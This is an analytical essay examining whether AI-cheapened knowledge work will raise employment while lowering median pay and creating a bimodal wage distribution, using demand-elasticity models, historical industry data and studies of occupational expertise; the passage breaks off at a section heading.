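# Will cheaper knowledge work through AI split pay into two peaks, with the upper one at a few large technology firms?

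## What does the claim say, and which facts would bear it out?

Knowledge work is paid work whose output is mainly information, such as software, legal documents, financial analysis or design. Generative AI, software that writes text and code on request, can now do much of it, and since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 economists have argued about how this will affect knowledge workers. Much of the argument is about unemployment, but another prediction is that AI will make knowledge work cheaper to produce and customers will buy so much more of it that more people will work in the field, while the typical worker will earn less. Workers would split into a large low-paid group and a small high-paid group employed by a few large technology firms.

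No single paper seems to make the whole argument, and most of the data that bear on it are American. The part people most often state in public is "more jobs, lower pay". Harvey (2026), in *AI May Not Take Your Job — But It Might Take Your Salary*, argues that cheaper software development sharply raises demand, so companies hire more people to build more things, but can pay each person less because the tools do more of the work. Harvey cites an 11 per cent rise in software engineering job postings over a year as evidence of the hiring, but offers no wage data to support the claim of lower pay. The idea predates the current tools. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey told Fortune (2023) that ChatGPT could bring much more competition among workers and so lower their wages.

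A fuller version of the claim appears in LSRX's *The Uberization of Software* (2026), a company blog post that compares programmers with New York taxi drivers. Yellow cabs and ride-hailing apps together made roughly 190 million trips a year in 2013 and 2014, and roughly 290 million in 2019. Meanwhile, the price of a medallion, the licence to run a yellow cab, fell by more than 80 per cent. LSRX also cites a study of American cities by Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, which found that Uber's arrival cut the relative earnings of existing taxi drivers by about 10 per cent while the number of self-employed drivers grew by nearly half.

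The taxi comparison fits the first half of the prediction better than the second. A medallion drew its value from a legal cap on the number of cabs. No such cap protects programmers, so part of the taxi owners' loss has no counterpart in software. According to LSRX, the surplus goes to the platform, which takes a cut of each trip. That cut is company revenue, and pay will have an upper peak only if a fair number of employees receive it as wages or stock.

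### Five links

Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, traces economists' seemingly inconsistent answers about AI and jobs to questions that roll several smaller ones together. The prediction about pay has the same trouble, and it is easier to test as a chain:

1. AI lowers the cost of producing knowledge work.
2. Demand grows enough for employment in knowledge work to rise.
3. The median wage, which half of workers earn less than and half earn more than, falls all the same.
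4. Pay forms two separate peaks, which statisticians call a bimodal distribution.
5. The upper peak, and much of the employment, sits at a few large technology firms.

Each link can hold while the next one fails. If each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 17 per cent chance of holding.

Cheaper production does not guarantee more jobs. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms through 300 million work events, such as code updates and calendar entries, as the firms took up AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. Where firms used AI agents, code review held up the work because reviewers took longer, commented more and asked for revisions more often. All the firms appear on one engineering-analytics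 platform, so the study may miss new companies that are founded because code is cheaper to produce.

More jobs do not guarantee lower pay. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that the US had more software developers per head of population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average salary had risen slightly, to $148,000. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares how earlier computerisation affected two clerical jobs over about four decades. Employment of inventory clerks grew by 175 per cent while their wages fell by 13 per cent, whereas employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent while their wages rose by 39 per cent.

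Median pay can fall under almost any distribution of pay. If every programmer took the same 20 per cent cut, the median would fall by 20 per cent, but a distribution with one peak would still have one. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model that comes closer to a split. In it, workers whom AI can fully replace earn a wage that falls with the price of AI, while workers who complement AI earn a premium. But the model also has a third group, who share in economic growth without earning that premium, and in a real distribution their pay could fill the gap between the other two groups.

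Pay can have two peaks without the upper one being at large technology firms. Starting pay for American lawyers has two peaks, and the upper one is at large law firms. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that in fast-moving fields small firms equipped with AI can pay more than large ones, because each employee has more capital and technology to work with and the firm must bid for every hire in the open market. High pay would then be spread across many employers. Extreme concentration is also possible without an upper peak. In one theoretical example in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI becomes so good at coordination that very large AI firms undercut human production, and human employers disappear along with the wage premium for human workers.

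### Most jobs, or most of the well-paid ones?

On the broad reading of the fifth link, a few large technology firms employ most knowledge workers. On the narrow reading, they employ most of the well-paid ones, and the low-paid majority works elsewhere.

The broad reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If the large firms employed 60 per cent of all knowledge workers and paid them all well, the median wage would fall within the high-paid group. For the median to be low, those firms would also have to employ a substantial share of the low-paid group. Testing the broad reading therefore requires headcounts by employer for both low-paid and high-paid jobs. Testing the narrow reading requires the share of top-paying jobs that are at the largest firms. That reading could be true even if those firms employed one knowledge worker in twenty.

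Some evidence already favours the narrow reading, at least for one speciality. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that the top firms take a rising share of the AI specialists who change employers. But AI specialists are a small part of knowledge work, and a firm can dominate their hiring while employing few people overall. A commentary in Fortune (2026) gives a reason to doubt the broad reading. It forecasts that developer employment may well pass its pre-AI peak, while the big platforms release software at roughly their current rate and most new software serves a single company's own needs. If so, most of the new jobs would be in ordinary businesses.

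### What the pay figures measure

Mean pay, which is total pay divided by the number of people, can rise while median pay falls. In an invented example, a field has 100 people whose pay runs evenly from $80,000 to $120,000, so the mean and the median are both $100,000. After AI arrives, the field grows to 150 people, of whom 110 earn about $70,000 and 40 earn about $250,000. The mean rises to $118,000, while the median falls to $70,000. The median stays within the low group as long as the high group is less than half of the workforce, so doubling the pay of those 40 people would not change it. Lemire's $148,000 is a mean, so it cannot show whether the median developer earns more or less than before.

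The median can also fall without anyone taking a pay cut. If 50 newcomers join the original 100 people at $70,000 each, and nobody else's pay changes, the median drops to about $90,000. The newcomers may have earned less in their previous jobs. A lower median in an occupation is therefore weaker evidence of lost income than it seems. Measuring whether people are losing income requires following the same people over time.

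American wages and salaries, adjusted for inflation, fell by 0.4 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to a CNBC story that the Chinese technology desk 凤凰网科技 relayed in *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026). Technology and professional services, which pay well, were cutting staff, while hotels, restaurants and health care, which pay less, were hiring. That shift alone lowers average pay, so the fall does not show that AI is responsible. In the same story, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected any industry's or group's wages, but he thinks its eventual effect in America may be more to lower pay than to reduce jobs.

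Writers on AI and pay often treat a fall in relative wages as a fall in absolute wages. The essay *AI won't eat your job, but it will eat your salary* argues that AI lets less skilled workers match skilled ones and so erodes the skill premium, which it defines as the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages. That ratio can shrink while both wages rise. One reader objected on this ground in the comments, arguing that fast productivity growth should raise purchasing power through higher salaries or lower prices. The same caution applies to the study by the investment firm Apollo that Axios summarised in *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, since wages that grow more slowly than in other occupations can still be rising.

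Whether the data show an upper peak may depend on what counts as pay. Total compensation is base pay plus bonuses and company stock, but many official wage statistics leave out the stock. A partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures told Fortune (2026) that stock grants alone can range from $2 million to $4 million at a late-stage start-up, so an upper peak could vanish from data that omit them. Counting everything that stock brings in, however, can confuse pay with wealth. The American Bazaar reports an estimate by the former Google engineer Debarghya Das that about 10,000 employees and founders connected to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have built up life-changing wealth, but this is not a measure of pay, and it includes founders. Pay at the lower peak may also be low only in relative terms. Tech Brew notes, in a piece on San Francisco workers who feel insecure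 on $180,000, that this salary puts an American household in roughly the top fifth by income.

Researchers who want to link any of this to AI usually sort occupations by AI exposure, a score that measures either how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, or how much of it people are observed using AI to do. The two measures can differ widely. Harvey cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that AI could in theory handle 94 per cent of computer science tasks while people were using it for 33 per cent. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, finds that better-paid workers are more exposed, though this depends on how they use AI. A high exposure score is compatible with either rising or falling pay. The scores also cover only occupations that already exist, so studies based on them can miss jobs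 that AI creates, as Brookings points out.

Pay is split into two peaks if its distribution at a given moment is bimodal, with a dip between the peaks. Pay can be very unequal with a single peak, if most people earn modest sums and progressively fewer earn larger ones. Polarisation is a change over time. In job polarisation, employment grows in low-paid and high-paid occupations and shrinks in the middle; in wage polarisation, wages grow faster at the bottom and the top than in the middle. Polarisation could thin out the middle for decades without producing a dip. For two peaks to form, something has to make pay cluster around two levels. Luu, in *Is dev compensation bimodal?*, doubts that software has such a mechanism, because employers there mostly set pay case by case.

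### The rival predictions

Four other outcomes have serious defenders. They differ from the claim in what a statistician would see.

| Prediction | Employment in knowledge work | Real median wage | Shape of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Rises | Falls | Two peaks |
| Pay compresses | Could go either way | Usually rises | One narrower peak |
| All pay rises | Could go either way | Rises | One peak, further up |
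| All pay falls | Falls in most versions | Falls | One peak, further down |
| The top tail lengthens | Could go either way | Changes little | One peak, longer tail |

AI could narrow pay gaps if it helps weaker workers most. Stanford's *Lower-skilled workers could earn more in an AI world* (2026) summarises research by the economist Lukas Althoff, who expects AI to simplify tasks so that lower-skilled people can move into better-paid roles. He thinks those who now earn least may gain most. The two-peak claim relies on a similar mechanism, in which AI lets people into jobs they could not do before. Both accounts can be right, because newcomers from worse-paid jobs gain while incumbents may lose, so the occupation's median pay can fall as pay gaps across the economy narrow.

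Those who expect all pay to rise also consider effects outside the exposed occupations. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* uses a model in which language models raise total real income by about 8.7 per cent and real wages rise in every occupation, partly because workers move out of the most affected jobs. If moving were harder than the model assumes, the gains would be more unequal.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that money flows to bottlenecks, the tasks machines do badly. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm and $4 a pound as corn chips, because transport, packaging and shops still need a lot of labour. It argues that workers do best if AI is vastly better than people at the tasks it takes over, since AI that is only slightly better would take jobs without lowering prices much.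 But even if workers as a whole gain, a programmer whose skill is no longer worth much would have to move to bottleneck work to share in the gain, so knowledge workers' median wage could still fall.

The same article concedes that full automation would leave workers with a tiny share of income. Others expect most people to lose out well before that. According to Futurism, the economist Robert Reich thinks most workers will probably get poorer or need extra jobs to keep their present pay. The camp that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "alarmed" expects demand for labour to collapse across large parts of the economy within a few years. Employment would then not rise, so the second link in the chain would fail.

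The claim is hardest to distinguish from the possibility that pay keeps a single peak but the top tail grows longer. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) simulates the Chinese labour market, using a language model to make the decisions of fewer than a thousand artificial workers. In the simulation, average pay in the bottom tenth rises from 47,000 to 50,000 yuan, while pay in the top tenth grows much faster. Simulated workers are weak evidence about real ones, but the pattern is plausible, and in a newspaper it would look like a society splitting in two. To support the claim over a longer tail, the full distribution of total compensation among knowledge workers would have to show a visible dip between the low-paid and high-paid groups, because a widening gap between the top and bottom tenths would fit either.

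## When does cheaper production lead to more jobs?

The second link holds only if customers buy much more knowledge work when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this response by the demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) uses a short model of a single industry to work out how large the elasticity has to be.

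Suppose each worker produces A units of output, so that L workers produce A × L. Suppose also that wages are the only cost and that competition drives the price down to cost. Each unit then takes 1/A of a worker's time and sells for w/A, where w is the wage. Customers buy an amount proportional to p^(−e), where p is the price and e is the elasticity, here a constant. Dividing the amount they buy by A gives the number of workers the industry needs, and putting w/A in place of p gives:

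L = k × w^(−e) × A^(e−1)

Here k stands for the size of the market. At a fixed wage, employment is proportional to A^(e−1). The −1 in the exponent is the labour that the technology saves on each unit, and the e is the extra sales that the lower price brings in. If A doubles, the price halves, and the rest depends on e:

| Elasticity | Quantity sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
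| 1 | Up 100% | No change |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |

Software sales can grow while programming jobs decline. In the top row, customers buy 41 per cent more software, but the industry needs 29 per cent fewer programmers. Wages are the only cost in this model, so everything customers spend goes to wages. At a given wage, employment therefore rises only if customers spend more in total on the product. A lower wage, for instance because AI lets more people do the work, would cut the price further and add more jobs.

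Economists call the case of e above 1 the Jevons paradox. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, recounts William Stanley Jevons's 19th-century argument that more efficient steam engines made coal-powered energy cheaper and hence more widely used. Similarly, if each program takes fewer hours of programmers' work, total hours can still rise because people want so many more programs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that this happens only if the work AI takes over still needs human skill alongside it. Otherwise, firms meet the extra demand by buying more AI, without hiring anyone.

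Cheaper production doesn't add jobs if the price stays the same. A seller with little competition may keep the saving as profit. Customers then buy the same amount as before, so doubling A halves employment, whatever the elasticity. The effect on jobs depends on how much of the saving the firm passes on. A firm that always charges 30 per cent above cost will still halve its price when its costs halve, so employment grows just as it would under competition, despite the higher price. But if A doubles and the price falls by only 29 per cent, employment falls by 16 per cent at an elasticity of 1.5. Under full competition, it would have risen by 41 per cent.

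### Cloth, steel and cars

In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen tested the model on up to two centuries of American data from three industries. In all three, jobs grew for decades while productivity rose quickly, then shrank while productivity kept rising.

| Industry | Breakthrough in the US | Productivity growth per year | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | Power loom, 1814 | 2.9% (1820–1995) | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
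| Steel | Bessemer process, 1856 | 2.4% (1860–1982) | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | Ford's assembly line, 1913 | 1.4% (1910–2007) | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the 19th century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the total labour needed to make it roughly tripled. The number of production workers in mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth later fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and in the steel industry from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports account for part of the decline, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the loss since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

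Bessen, in *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, attributes the turn to changes in how people used cloth. In the early 19th century the average adult owned one set of clothing, so people bought much more cloth when its price fell. By the middle of the 20th century most people had full closets, and cheaper cloth went into draperies and upholstery. Customers buy for their most valuable uses first, then for less valuable ones as the price keeps falling, until few uses are left.

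Along one of the demand curves that Bessen considers, the elasticity falls in proportion to the price. If an industry starts with an elasticity of 4 and equal improvements in technology each halve the price, the first halving multiplies employment by 3.7 and the second by 1.4. By then the elasticity has reached 1 and employment has peaked. The third halving cuts employment by 18 per cent, and the fourth cuts it by a further 36 per cent.

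Bessen's fitted curves follow consumption closely, though he calls the elasticities very rough. He also checked whether prices followed productivity, as his model requires. In textiles and steel they mostly did, except that steel prices rose faster than wages between 1974 and 1982. But cotton sheeting and steel rails are standard goods, and a customer can change supplier more easily than a company can replace its payroll software. Software firms may well pass on less of their savings. Bessen also picked industries that became famous for their growth, so we can't use his results to estimate how often demand is as elastic as it was in those industries when a new technology arrives.

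Faster technology brings the shift from job growth to job loss sooner, though its speed does not determine whether jobs grow or shrink. Textile productivity grew 2.9 per cent a year, taking about 24 years to double. If AI doubled programmers' output every two years, the software market could go through in under a decade the changes that took the cloth market a century. Bessen limited his predictions about AI to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets might become saturated after that.

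### How elastic is demand for software?

There seems to be no good published estimate. Economists have too little timely data on AI in general, and The Argument reports that Alex Imas of the University of Chicago has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more.

Demand for software may be highly elastic, because a lot of useful software has never been worth its cost. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) gives the examples of programs for a single person, a single situation or a temporary need, which become worth writing once development is cheap. It leaves open the empirical question of whether total demand will grow faster than costs fall. Some evidence suggests that it may not. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites research on software marketplaces that found more new applications but no matching rise in total use. People have limited time to use software,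 however little it costs.

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sorted a million requests that businesses' own programs had sent to Claude into tasks, and compared how much each task cost with how often it came up. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1 per cent more came up 0.29 per cent less often. If we took 0.29 as the missing estimate of the elasticity of demand for software, it would imply heavy job losses.

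The estimate by Appel and colleagues measures demand for AI calls, which are an input to software as electricity is an input to cloth. Suppose calls make up 5 per cent of the cost of a program, and each program needs a fixed number of them. A 10 per cent cut in the price of calls then makes software only 0.5 per cent cheaper. If the elasticity of demand for software is 2, software sales rise by 1 per cent, and so does the number of calls. The elasticity of demand for calls is therefore only 0.1, even though the elasticity for software is 2. The estimate also compares different tasks in a single month, August 2025, and their costs differ mainly because some need longer inputs and outputs. It therefore does not show what happens when the price of the same task falls. Appel and colleagues call the exercise preliminary.

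*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI models is just above one, and suggests there is limited scope for a Jevons effect. This result, too, is about whether businesses spend more on AI as it gets cheaper, and doesn't show whether they hire more programmers.

### Software jobs up to late 2026

Without an elasticity, the next best evidence is what has happened to jobs. The job site Indeed publishes an index of American software postings that sets February 2020 at 100. According to Malo and colleagues, the index stood at 233.9 in February 2022, 142.5 when ChatGPT came out and 78.3 in October 2026, so more than half of the fall came before ChatGPT. Postings rose only 0.8 per cent over the year to late January 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the site's research arm. Almost all of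 the recovery came in 2026. The index was still at 67.4 in early December 2025 (FRED, *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, 2025), and it rose about 16 per cent from that low base over the next ten months.

Cheaper software is one possible reason for the rebound, but hiring picked up elsewhere too. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years* (2026) covers the whole American economy in October. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) describes a recovery in software listings led by senior and AI-related roles rather than a general surge in demand for programmers. Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) finds that at technology companies, demand for engineers has stalled and most of the growth in tech jobs is outside software. If both the Indeed index and Rachitsky's figures are right, the new demand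 for programmers probably comes largely from other kinds of business.

Job postings count advertisements, and a company that loses few staff needs to advertise few jobs. Employment has changed much less than postings. Malo and colleagues report that American software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, 1.7 per cent below their peak in November 2022. That figure includes the publishers' salespeople and accountants and leaves out programmers at banks and hospitals. Flat employment alongside much higher productivity would suggest an elasticity near 1, but it would be equally consistent with publishers having kept the savings instead of cutting prices, or not having saved much yet. Interest rates and the American tax treatment of software development also changed over the same period. So far the employment figures give the second link little support but don't refute it.

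### Customers who build their own

Some of the new demand may never reach a software company. Malo and colleagues studied whether organisations have begun to write their own software with coding agents, AI systems that plan, write and test code over many steps. They cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because its staff could make what they needed with such agents. Nobody knows how much spending that represents, or how well these tools work.

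American investment figures show no such shift. Packaged software rose from 46.3 per cent of software investment in 2022 to 49.6 per cent in 2025, while in-house software fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent. But the national accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figures stay the same if the same staff write twice as much. A survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow suggests that much of the software built in-house adds to what firms buy rather than replacing it. Of 13,338 respondents who build software in-house, 77 per cent write small scripts and only 19 per cent are replacing a paid vendor. A small script for one team is the sort of low-value use that is worthwhile only when code is cheap.

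The effect on employment depends on who builds the tool. If a hospital hires a programmer to direct the agents, that adds a knowledge-work job outside the software industry. If an accountant builds it between other duties, output rises but nobody is hired. Customers who can credibly build their own tools also limit what vendors can charge, which would push vendors to pass on savings they might otherwise keep.

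Writing the code is only part of the cost, though. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, an open-source project that used agents to produce 12 applications modelled on products such as Photoshop and Excel. It reached 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, but according to its own plans, the typical application is about half ready for real work. Somebody still has to test, connect and maintain the result, so the price of dependable software falls by much less than the price of code.

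Other kinds of knowledge work may respond differently. Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance services such as design and writing, had 21.9 per cent fewer active buyers in its latest quarter than a year earlier, and its management partly blamed AI for weaker demand in the work most exposed to automation. An earlier wave of automation affected legal discovery, the search through documents for evidence in a lawsuit. Bessen notes that employment of paralegals nevertheless grew as the market for electronic discovery boomed.

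### When AI fills the whole position

In Bessen's formula, technology only multiplies what people produce, so the job always needs a worker. History mostly supports this. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. In 2019 he expected AI to keep automating parts of jobs for another decade or two. That assumption is less safe for programming now. Malo and colleagues measure software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and calculate that the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

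Once AI can fill a position by itself, an elasticity above 1 no longer protects human jobs. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a labour market in which 300 people look for work at 25 firms while AI systems apply for the same openings at 70 per cent of the human wage. At an elasticity of 1.5, the arrival of AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points. The firms expand from 245 positions to 291, but AI fills more than a third of them, and about 22 fewer people have work. At an elasticity of 4, the firms grow enough to absorb most of the AI workers, and unemployment rises by only 0.7 points. Human employment falls in both cases, although the simple formula predicts a rise.

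Fofanah chose the parameters to show a mechanism, so the numbers are not forecasts. Some results also depend on the assumption that AI applies for jobs everywhere at once. In the simulation, AI that costs exactly as much as a person displaces more people than cheap AI does, because it still wins openings but gives firms no savings to expand with. A real company would have little reason to buy AI at that price. The model also holds wages fixed, so people cannot keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. In a real market, some of the harm would probably take the form of lower wages rather than unemployment.

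## How can employment rise while the median wage falls?

When customers want more of what an occupation produces, employers usually have to raise pay to attract more workers, so employment and wages rise together. For wages to fall instead, the number of people able and willing to do the work has to grow faster than demand. AI could cause this by letting people without a programmer's training build software, or people without a law degree draft contracts. Monopsony power, an employer's ability to pay less without losing many workers, can also hold wages down, but on its own it tends to reduce employment.

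### A larger pool of workers

Bessen's formula gives the number of workers an industry needs at a given wage, L = k × w^(−e) × A^(e−1). The number of people who offer to work depends on the wage too:

L = N × w^s

Here N is the size of the pool of qualified people, and s is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the number offering to work rises when the wage rises by one per cent. The wage settles where the two numbers match:

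w = (k × A^(e−1) / N)^(1/(e+s))

Suppose that demand has an elasticity of 1.5, supply has an elasticity of 1, and AI doubles what each worker produces. The outcome then depends on how many more people AI allows to do the job:

| Growth in the qualified pool | Wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up 15% | Up 15% |
| 41% | No change | Up 41% |
| 100% | Down 13% | Up 74% |
| 200% | Down 26% | Up 122% |

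The wage falls if the pool of workers grows by more than a factor of A^(e−1), which is how much demand for workers grows at an unchanged wage. The supply elasticity affects the size of the wage change but not its direction. With a demand elasticity of 2, doubling productivity would lower the wage only if the pool more than doubled. More elastic demand therefore makes the second link of the chain more likely to hold and the third less likely.

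With an elasticity below 1, the wage falls even if nobody new qualifies, but employment also falls unless the pool of qualified workers grows a lot. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling both productivity and the pool would halve the wage and leave employment unchanged.

### Expertise as a barrier to entry

Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), explain how automation can change the size of the pool of workers who qualify for an occupation. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and assume that each worker has to do every task that machines don't. Almost any adult can do the generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light goods. The other tasks require expertise, a capability that not every worker has, and people who lack it can't enter the occupation. Workers who can do a harder task can also do the easier ones, so the hardest task left to humans determines who qualifies.

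When a machine takes over one of the easier tasks in a job, workers spend more time on the hard ones and produce more. Nobody new qualifies for the job, so their pay rises. When a machine takes over the hardest task, workers also produce more, but people who could never do that task can now take the job. These newcomers gain, but their arrival pushes down the wage of existing workers.

The full model ranks occupations by their hardest task and assumes automation moves from easier tasks to harder ones. An occupation's wage rises as automation approaches its hardest task. When automation reaches that task, the wage drops suddenly to the level of generic work and employment jumps. The wage then starts rising again, while employment slowly shrinks. If programming follows this path, rising pay in the first years of AI would not rule out a sharp fall later.

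### Clerks, taxi drivers and proofreaders

The two clerical jobs whose fortunes diverged after 1980 show both outcomes. Computers took over much of the routine work in each.

| Occupation (US) | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

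Accounting clerks gave up basic recording and arithmetic and kept the problems that took training to solve. Inventory clerks used to compute prices and check stock against specifications. After software and handheld scanners took over that work, they mostly counted, weighed and shelved goods, which far more people could do. Inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks in 1980 and about a third less in 2018. These pay figures are geometric means, so a few very high earners affect them less than they would an ordinary average.

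Taxi drivers are another example. They used to need a detailed knowledge of local streets, but GPS navigation made it unnecessary. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson describes the result as lower wages but many more drivers. The figures in *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026) named after the paper, are less stark. America had about two and a half times as many taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2018 as in 2000. Their average hourly pay rose by about 4 per cent over those years, compared with about 6 per cent for other workers. Ride-hailing apps also spread during this period and opened the trade to drivers without a medallion, so GPS probably explains only part of the increase in drivers.

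The opposite happened to proofreaders, who are closer to the knowledge workers in the claim. Between 1980 and 2018, their employment fell by 60 per cent while their hourly pay rose by 44 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for other workers. Most of the tasks that disappeared were simple, such as placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board.

Inventory clerks and taxi drivers lost the expert part of their jobs, but shelves still needed stocking and cars still needed drivers. If AI took over the expert part of programming, it is less clear what work would remain for all the newcomers. They might decide what the software should do and check that it works as intended, but that may also require expertise.

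### Measuring expertise from words

To find out whether the clerks were typical, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that covered every occupation. They started from the idea that specialists develop their own words for things that they discuss often and outsiders rarely discuss. A rare word therefore suggests expertise if it mostly turns up in one subject, as "elasticity" does, rather than in many, as "pernicious" does.

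They took their word scores from a guide based on 60,000 samples of educational texts. The guide scores each word by how often it occurs and how widely it is spread across subjects. They corrected the scores of rare but easy words, such as "mop", using a list of words that American fourth-graders know. A task's expertise is the average score of the words in its description, and an occupation's expertise is the average across its tasks. The method underrates specialised work described in common words, such as "analyze", "test" and "develop". This often happens with technical jobs, so the method may understate the expertise in programming.

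The task descriptions come from two US government catalogues of occupations, published in 1977 and 2018. The catalogues almost never describe a task in the same words, so Autor and Thompson used an OpenAI model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They used these lists to compare tasks, counting a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was similar enough, and a 2018 task as added if no 1977 task was. File clerks, for example, stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computers.

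They then compared these changes with wages and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. The estimates in the table compare occupations within the same broad group and hold the other kind of change constant.

| Change in the occupation's tasks | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | Up 1.8% | Down 5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | Up 3.3% | Up 14% |

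Reducing the expertise a job requires lowers its wage and raises its employment, as an increase in the supply of workers would, while removing tasks lowers both, as a fall in demand would. Raising the expertise required or adding tasks has the reverse effects. Automating expert tasks can both make a job easier to enter and leave less work in it. By these estimates, if an occupation lost a tenth of its tasks, net of new ones, the expertise it requires would have to fall by more than a quarter of a standard deviation before its employment grew relative to other occupations.

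On its own, expertise accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in wage growth between occupations and about 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth.

Something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay, so Autor and Thompson looked separately at routine tasks, the rule-following work that computers could take over. Two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks had vanished. Relative wages fell in occupations with a predicted loss of expertise and rose in those with a predicted gain.

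The matching result for employment is weaker. With nearly all occupations included, the predicted change in expertise has no clear effect on employment. An effect appears only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations whose employment collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators. Their model assumes that every job contains some work that machines can't do, and these four jobs apparently had too little of it. AI that can fill a whole position would make such exceptions more common. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

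### Pay cuts and newcomers

An occupation's median wage can fall because newcomers join on low pay, even if no existing worker takes a pay cut. Suppose five workers earn $80,000, $90,000, $100,000, $110,000 and $120,000, so the median is $100,000. If four people join on $60,000, $65,000, $70,000 and $75,000, the median drops to $80,000. It would also drop to $80,000 if nobody joined and the original five each took a 20 per cent pay cut, so the median alone can't show whether existing workers are paid less.

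In Autor and Thompson's model, when an occupation loses its expert tasks, pay falls for people already in the job and less skilled workers enter it. They tried to separate these two effects in their data and found signs of both, but the estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed. The fall in inventory clerks' pay may therefore partly reflect the arrival of less skilled clerks, and the rise in accounting clerks' pay may partly reflect the departure of the lowest-paid ones. The study of Uber by Frey and colleagues is better evidence that people already in the job lose pay, because it found that existing taxi drivers' relative earnings fell.

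### When firms redraw the jobs

Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1. They acknowledge that accounting clerks' jobs may instead have disappeared because customers needed little more bookkeeping once it became cheap.

They also take the bundle of tasks in each job as given, whereas firms can change it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models what happens when they do. For example, a law firm might have associates who draft documents and partners who advise clients. Once AI can draft, the firm could simplify the associate's job and fill it with lower-paid people, or it could give the AI to the partners and eliminate the associates' positions. Gans finds that automation can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task. Employment would then shrink where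 Autor and Thompson's model predicts growth. According to Gans, studies that treat jobs as fixed can even be wrong about whether AI raises or lowers wages.

Legal barriers can keep people out of jobs they have become able to do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the expertise a job requires depends partly on regulation, such as occupational licensing. If AI made both law and programming easier, newcomers would probably enter programming first, because American lawyers need a licence to practise and programmers don't.

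Retraining also takes time. In the simulations in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026), AI makes it easier to move between occupations, and about 80 per cent of the effect on wage inequality occurs within nine years. In the worked example, productivity might double well before the pool of workers does. Wages would then rise by up to 15 per cent at first, and fall to 13 per cent below their starting point only after the newcomers had arrived.

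### Does AI take the expert part of the job?

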